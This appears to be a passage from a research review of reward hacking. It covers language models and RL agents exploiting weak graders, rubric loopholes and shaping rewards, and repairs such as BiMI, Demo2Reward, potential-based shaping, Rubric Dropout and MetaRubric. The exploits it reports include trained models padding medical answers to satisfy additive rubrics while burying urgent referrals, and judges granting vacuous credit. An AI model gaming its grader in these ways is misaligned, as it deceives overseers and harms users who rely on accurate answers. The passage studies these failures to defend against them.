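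Before training, the weak grader wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3 per cent of its medical judgements, measured against the majority verdict of three frontier models. Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what share of the criteria that the model newly satisfied during training, according to its grader, all three frontier models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The model's improvement with the weak grader was thus concentrated in that grader's mistakes, which were a much smaller share of its judgements before training.

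The mistakes were mostly partial matches, like those Huang and colleagues described for agents in games. In about a third of 53,447 cases, the grader accepted a response that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. In others, the response only implied the required claim, or mentioned the right topic without making the claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

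A better grader therefore reduces this kind of exploitation, but it didn't ensure better answers. In the medical run with the strong grader, frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4 per cent when they judged without one. After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

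Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are lopsided. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, make up 90.2 per cent of the total weight, while criteria that reward it for being correct or leaving something out make up only 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. As the answers got longer, they also contained more false claims. These figures fit the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by training on a more balanced rubric.

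### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, that adding up the criteria causes the problem. Suppose a rubric for advice about a sick child has six equally weighted criteria. Three concern urgency: send the family to hospital, name the danger signs and tell them not to wait. The other three concern fluids, rest and how to take a temperature. An answer that meets only the three urgent criteria scores 3/6 = 0.5, while one that covers everything except sending the family to hospital scores 5/6 = 0.83.

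The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage of the detailed rubrics, the kind of score that training optimised, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The model's appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, not used in training, that measured whether it made the right decision for the user. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

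The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless change of wording.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the example of the sick child, the second answer would lose all its credit for urgency and drop to 0.5, the same score as the first. It would still get half the reward without sending the child to hospital, because the groups' scores are added together.

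The results show the same limit:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Criteria added up, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points compared with adding up the criteria, but it was still far below the untrained model's level. Asking the grader for one overall score worked just as well in medicine, so the strict rule that every criterion in a group must hold doesn't seem essential. The improvement came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

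Shorter answers barely helped, which suggests that wordiness was not the model's only problem. But changing how the criteria combine recovered less than 40 per cent of the loss. The rest may come from rubrics that reward additions and rarely penalise them, as Mahmoud and colleagues described. ProRubric's answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The two explanations could both be right, and neither study tested a rubric that thoroughly corrected both faults. A different remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out criteria at random during training.

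Judgements without a rubric are not a neutral measure of quality either, because they can depend on the judge. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of comparisons and another in 90.3 per cent. The medical result is firmer because both judges preferred the untrained model and the physicians' criteria supported the same conclusion.

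The damage also depends on the subject. When the criteria were added up, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Responses gained a lot of reward just for naming an item in medicine, but almost none in writing or science, where criteria often require work such as deriving a result. That explains why medicine suffered most, but not why writing improved. The researchers suggest that a model trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

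## Experiments with repaired rewards

To test whether one property of a reward made an agent fail, researchers can change only that property and train again. If true success rises, the property was probably part of the cause. Most repairs change several things at once, so researchers need controls to separate the effects.

### Paying once, and paying less for frequent signals

In 2024 Huang and colleagues followed their tests of reward models with a repair called BiMI, short for "binary mutual information". It replaces the similarity score with a yes or no. To set the cut-off q, they take pairs of behaviour and instruction that really match and choose q so that a fixed share of them, such as 90 per cent, score at least that much. The agent gets the reward for an instruction only once, whereas the earlier scheme kept paying until the total reached 2.0. The reward also shrinks if the model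 reports the same instruction too often:

reward = max(m − p, 0)

Here m is 1 if the score reaches q and 0 otherwise. The discount p is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training on which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model classifies "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 60 per cent of steps, regardless of where the agent is, the reward for that instruction drops to 0.4. If it classifies "jump over the skull" as fulfilled on only 2 per cent of steps, that reward drops only to 0.98.

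The discount therefore works only against common errors. If the model misreads two steps out of 200 as a jump over the skull, the mistaken reward is still 0.99. The cut-off is set using true matches alone, so it limits how many successes the model misses but not how many false positives it produces.

The table gives the results for the PixL2R reward model, next to agents without any language reward:

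| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (exploration bonus) alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R, original reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| PixL2R, one-time yes-or-no reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| PixL2R, original reward and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| PixL2R, full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

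In Minigrid, the original language reward had halved PPO's score. The full repair tripled that reduced score, a reported gain of 199 per cent, which put it about 50 per cent above PPO alone. Most of the gain came from the one-time yes-or-no reward. In Crafter, the one-time reward helped a little, but the discount for frequent signals more than cancelled the gain and left the score 15 per cent below the original. The other reward model, ELLM-, showed the same pattern. An agent in Crafter has to repeat some actions, such as collecting wood, so a frequent signal may mean that it is doing well.

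Combining BiMI with the exploration bonus improved on the original reward by 88 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge and 364 per cent in Minigrid. A fairer comparison is with the exploration bonus alone. Adding the repaired language reward to that bonus raised the score by about half in Montezuma's Revenge and almost not at all in Minigrid, where the repair mainly stopped the language reward from doing harm. In Crafter, every agent with a language reward still did worse than plain PPO, so the errors that BiMI targets can't have been the only problem there.

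Maps of the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge support the intended explanation. With BiMI, rewards clustered at important places, and agents got very little reward for falling off cliffs. The agents also picked up the key more often. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards and may overstate the harm from false positives, and that small enough rewards for partial matches could help exploration.

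### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge and the learning algorithm alone and changed only the text of the task. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations, three in simulation and ten on a real robot, with labels that show when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration into one clip per time step, as in the nut-assembly test. A second VLM then looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The method adopts the proposal if it raises

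true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. With these weights, one extra percentage point of false positives carries the same penalty as rejecting every finished clip. The search stops after 100 proposals, and the instruction stays fixed while the robot trains.

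On the task of putting a can into the right container, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best rewrite scored 1.007. It made the judge reject every unfinished clip, but the judge then accepted only 68.8 per cent of the finished ones. A judge that always answers "no" would score 1.000, though it would be useless for training. The search rarely recovered once it found an instruction that produced such a judge, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

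The rewritten instruction reduced the judge's false positives but made it miss more real successes, nearly a third of those in the demonstrations. Agents trained with it still did clearly better on the can task, which is some of the best evidence that false positives had been holding them back.

Across four MetaWorld tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success by up to 40 per cent. When pushing a mug under a coffee machine, agents did nearly as well as with a correct reward. The rewritten instructions also matched or beat the originals with a second learning algorithm, and repeated searches found different instructions that worked about equally well. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, the real robot's success was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction.

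Many of the new instructions describe the finished scene in detail, for example by saying that the mug must be fully under the machine. Others are wrong about the scene but match how the VLM perceives it, such as one that describes a blue stick as red. With every new instruction, the judge rejected all the unfinished clips in the demonstrations. The rise in true success suggests that much of this improvement carried over to training, which the demonstration results alone would only weakly support. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the improvement may not carry over if the camera view or lighting changes.

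### Learned scores used as potentials

A potential-based reward can't make exploiting a loophole more rewarding than finishing the task, even if the underlying score is wrong. Three systems from 2026 build the potential from a learned score, and they satisfy the theorem's conditions to different degrees.

Müller and Kudenko show a small VLM pairs of images and ask which is closer to the goal. They fit a score to the answers, map it to the range from 0 to 0.9 and set it to zero in final states. The agent learns from stored experience, so they recalculate all the stored shaping rewards whenever the score changes. This keeps the guarantee, provided the images show enough to give each state a single score.

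For comparison, they followed an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, and added a score learned in much the same way directly to the task reward. This worked about as well as the potential on two of five tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but kept agents from learning good policies on the other three. The potential sped up learning on all five. The two methods don't collect labels in exactly the same way, but the result is what the theory predicts if the direct reward made some unfinished behaviour too valuable.

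The VLM's labels were right only 48 to 59 per cent of the time on the four MetaWorld tasks, while always picking the same image would have been right 49.5 per cent of the time. The VLM preferred the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons, regardless of which image came second. On the two tasks where its labels were no better than chance, the potential still did slightly better than the task reward alone.

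Müller and Kudenko then replaced the VLM with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. Even with every label wrong, agents learned the task. They started more slowly than agents with only the task reward but later overtook them. Because the potential then pointed away from the goal, it can't have guided the agents there, but it may have helped by making them move around more. Part of the benefit in the other experiments may therefore also be unrelated to the accuracy of the VLM's labels.

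A better score still matters for speed. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that many progress models learn from successful demonstrations, using elapsed time as the measure of progress. Time and progress increase together in a successful demonstration, but when a robot drops a cup, time keeps passing and the model may reward the drop.

Nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after a drop, but it is clearly less than just before. Nie and colleagues therefore labelled comparisons within attempts, using records from a collection of about 100,000 robot runs. Let a be the model's score before the drop, r its score after the robot has picked the cup up again, and p its score in between. Training adds the penalty

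max(p − min(a, r) + margin, 0)²

With a = 0.60, r = 0.55 and a margin of 0.10, a score of 0.50 for the dropped cup gets a penalty of 0.0025, and a score of 0.45 or lower gets none. Labels based on elapsed time set the overall scale, and these penalties correct the direction of local changes.

The resulting score is used as a potential, which is set to zero in final states and stays fixed while the robot learns. The score's input includes a short stretch of past video, so the guarantee holds if the state includes that history, as with LEARN.

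Nie and colleagues kept the form of the reward constant and changed only how they trained the score. They tested each version on four long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Success averaged over the course of training was 19.6 per cent with elapsed-time labels alone and 36.7 per cent with the added comparisons. Adding preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4 per cent. Showing the model the extra attempts without the penalty gave 19.1 per cent, so the gain came from the comparisons. All these rewards were potential-based, so rewards with the same guarantee can lead to very different learning speeds.

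A model trained further on the comparisons alone got more of them right than any other model, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, too little to guide a robot. Even the combined model still often misses lost progress. It gave the right order in only 54 per cent of tests on failed attempts where progress was lost for good, up from 42 per cent.

Over 40 LIBERO tasks, the final version raised average success by 18 percentage points compared with the task reward alone. On real robots after 30 minutes of training, it reached 60.0 per cent success on three insertion tasks, compared with 23.3 per cent for the task reward alone and 37.8 per cent for Robometer, another learned progress model. On three easier tasks, it reached 90.0 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the task reward alone and 81.7 per cent for Robometer.

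Krack and colleagues trained their model, Rewarding DINO, on rewards that programmers had written for 24 simulated tasks. The training data included random behaviour as well as expert demonstrations, because an agent that starts from scratch behaves almost randomly. The model ranks two situations correctly more than 80 per cent of the time if their true rewards differ by a moderate amount. Krack and colleagues add its score, in potential-based form, to a success reward. They warn about hidden parts of the state, but they say that the two cameras in their simulator usually show the whole scene.

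PPO agents trained on eight tasks for up to a million steps each. They solved most of the tasks only with the predicted shaping or the original hand-written reward, and none solved the assembly task. No run used the score as a direct reward, so the experiment shows that the potential helped exploration but not that it prevented hacking.

The model did poorly on closing a drawer, a task it had not seen in training. Its accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, partly because the true reward for this task is nearly always zero until the drawer closes. The model also gave a fairly high score at the start and a lower one as the expert's arm moved away to get into position. A potential with that shape penalises a necessary step, and the agent recovers the loss only later, if it finishes the task.

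### Reward code that a language model revises

A reward written as a program is easier to repair because a language model can read and rewrite it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this mainly on MiniGrid tasks such as DoorKey, where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the reward code, and an agent trains on it for 500 attempts. If the agent's average reward is above 0.5 but its success rate is below 0.2, a diagnostic program warns of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model uses the warning to revise the code, up to three times, before the full training run.

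One early reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of attempts. These experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so 100 forward steps give a discounted return of 0.02 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 1.27. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, walking in circles for long enough yields more than finishing, so fixing the behaviour requires changing the reward function.

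Revision seemed to work very well. The table gives success rates in per cent, including several controls:

| Reward code | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Written once | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Written once, agent trained for longer | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Revised after seeing only the results | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revised with a general list of common faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revised with the list and specific warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

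Longer training explains part of the gain in KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a door, but none of the gain in DoorKey. Another try without advice didn't reliably help. The general list of faults accounted for much of the improvement, and the further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance.

If the list matters most, a language model could use it from the start, so Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a full description of the game before the models wrote any code. They then compared each first version with its revision. Claude Haiku's revision raised success in DoorKey from 79.2 to 94.6 per cent but lowered it in KeyCorridor from 52.1 to 46.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5's revision raised success in KeyCorridor from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the six differences was statistically significant. Writing three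 reward functions and keeping the best also reached 92.3 per cent in DoorKey. Better reward code helps, but the case for revising it after watching an agent fail is weaker than it seemed from the first results.

Hacking warnings can also make results worse. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent. Warnings did the most harm in simulated running and hopping, which have no defined point of success. The diagnostic program recorded high rewards and a success rate of zero, so it issued a hacking warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In the hopping task, agents scored 525 with the revised reward, compared with 882 with the default reward and the same number of attempts.

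### Milestones that follow the agent's own successes

A fixed list of instructions can hold an agent back once it finds a better route, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge when agents discovered a shortcut past the ladder. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADMIRE, a method meant to avoid this in language models that operate phone apps. When an agent completes a task, a second language model extracts a list of milestones from the attempt, such as clicking the search button. If the agent later finds a better way, the second model updates the list.

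At each step, ADMIRE measures the embedding similarity between a description of the agent's action and the next milestone. Milestones count only if they are reached in order. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns a reward equal to the fraction of milestones reached, and the steps that reached them earn a bonus. An attempt that fails after reaching four of five milestones therefore earns at least 0.8 per step, before the reward is multiplied by a weight that shrinks during training.

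With a seven-billion-parameter model, a changing list of milestones raised average success over two sets of phone tasks from 45.2 to 52.6 per cent. Rewarding only the outcome gave 45.4 per cent, and fixed milestones that people wrote in advance gave 52.2 per cent. The changing list did better than the fixed one on one set of tasks (44.0 against 41.4 per cent) and worse on the other (61.1 against 63.0). With a smaller model, its average advantage was somewhat larger (44.3 against 42.0 per cent). Most of the benefit thus came from having milestones at all, and updating them mainly saves people the work of writing them.

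Removing the per-step credit for failed attempts caused the largest loss in the ablations, which suggests that agents needed help to get from partial to full success. Zheng and colleagues describe the milestones as verifiable, but the matching relies on the description of an action without checking its result. An agent that presses the right button at the wrong time could still get credit. ADMIRE also needs at least one success before it can create milestones for a task, so it can't help with tasks the agent never completes.

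### Rubrics that change during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric's text unchanged but ignores a random subset of its criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to keep the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion often doesn't count.

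They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate test questions every 20 steps. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the cheaper judge's score on the full training rubrics:

| Subject and rubric | Stronger judge, best score | Stronger judge, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
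|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

With the fixed rubric in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test answers kept rising to 72 per cent. Dropping criteria from the rubric barely changed the peak but slowed the decline. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout, compared with 21.5 points with the fixed rubric. The advantage lasted when training continued for two passes through the data. However, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results in medicine than dropping none. A developer who can afford the stronger judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

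A simple calculation helps explain why dropout only slows the decline. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 4 and the other by meeting four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both leads average 2, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a one-criterion trick noisier, but on average the trick is still worth as much as an equal lead spread over several criteria. Yang and colleagues prove this for scores before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, and offer it as an intuition for why the method works.

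Many rubrics contain pairs of nearly identical criteria. If dropout removes each criterion independently with 50 per cent probability, it removes both members of a pair in only a quarter of training steps, so a trick that satisfies them still earns some reward in the other three quarters. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

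In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trace part of the problem to judges that reward empty assurances. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit".

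To measure it, they took 1,000 responses that the training judges had marked as meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could justify the mark. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82.0 per cent of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini accepted 93.1 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 95.0 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the essential content lowered acceptance by only 11.1 percentage points more than deleting generic statements.

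In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so the stent response should get little reward for a question it doesn't contain. A small separate model must also answer factual questions using only the response, and the policy gets more reward if that model succeeds. This second check doesn't depend on how the judge interprets the rubric.

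After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often fails. It also revises vague wording, for instance by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on separate cases and keeps the original meaning. The complete method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with training on a static judge, depending on the model. That comparison tests the stricter scoring, the factual questions and the changing rubric together, so it doesn't show how much the revisions contributed.

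Yang and colleagues also tested a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses to the same prompt differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for the fixed rubric, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was already learning to game. MetaRubric chooses criteria by failure rate, uses a separate round of grading to find the failures, and never gives an optional criterion more weight than an essential one. These limits may avoid the problem, but the two methods haven't been tested the same way.

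### What the repairs cost

The repairs add work at different stages. If Demo2Reward has three demonstrations of 100 steps each, it needs 300 judgements for each proposed instruction, so ten searches of 100 proposals each need 300,000. Training afterwards takes no more computation than before. Revising reward code can add as many as 1,500 practice attempts to a run of 3,000. Rubric Dropout needs no extra judgements for training, but the stronger judge that revealed the decline costs 20 times as much per word as the training judge. MetaRubric requires more scores for every response.

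Changing the reward also makes the agent's estimates of future reward and the rewards stored with its past experience out of date. Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored rewards, but this takes time, and the agent must still relearn its estimates. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by training again on the final code, and MetaRubric keeps its rubric fixed within each stage. BiMI's discount changes after every round, so an agent can lose reward for an instruction just because it has learned to follow it.

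Any revision can also introduce a new fault. For example, one instruction found by Demo2Reward tells the judge to ignore slight rotation or minor misalignment. This probably stops the judge from rejecting good work, but it might also lead the judge to accept a part that doesn't quite fit. Checks on separate cases, like those in MetaRubric, catch some of these faults but have the same weakness as any test done before training.

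### Which loopholes each repair removes

Potential-based rewards are the only repair here that can stop every shaping loophole from earning more than finishing the task, however wrong the score is. They need a correct reward for completing the task, along with the theorem's other conditions. Demo2Reward and the rubric methods have no such task reward, because the judge's verdict is the main or only reward. There, a loophole disappears only if the judge stops making the mistake behind it. Demo2Reward and MetaRubric can remove some loopholes this way but leave others. Rewarding each instruction only once, as BiMI does, stops loops but not a dead end that earns a high reward on the first visit. Revised code can remove a bonus for walking in circles if the language model identifies the fault. Rubric Dropout doesn't remove any of these loopholes, because exploiting them remains as valuable on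 average.

Even when finishing the task already earns the most reward, the agent needs help to discover this. BiMI's exploration bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Event2Reward helps with more accurate signals of progress, and ADMIRE helps by giving credit for milestones reached in failed attempts. A potential alone does not ensure that the agent will make this discovery. If the potential is highest at a locked door, the agent would still earn more by fetching the key, but it may never try.
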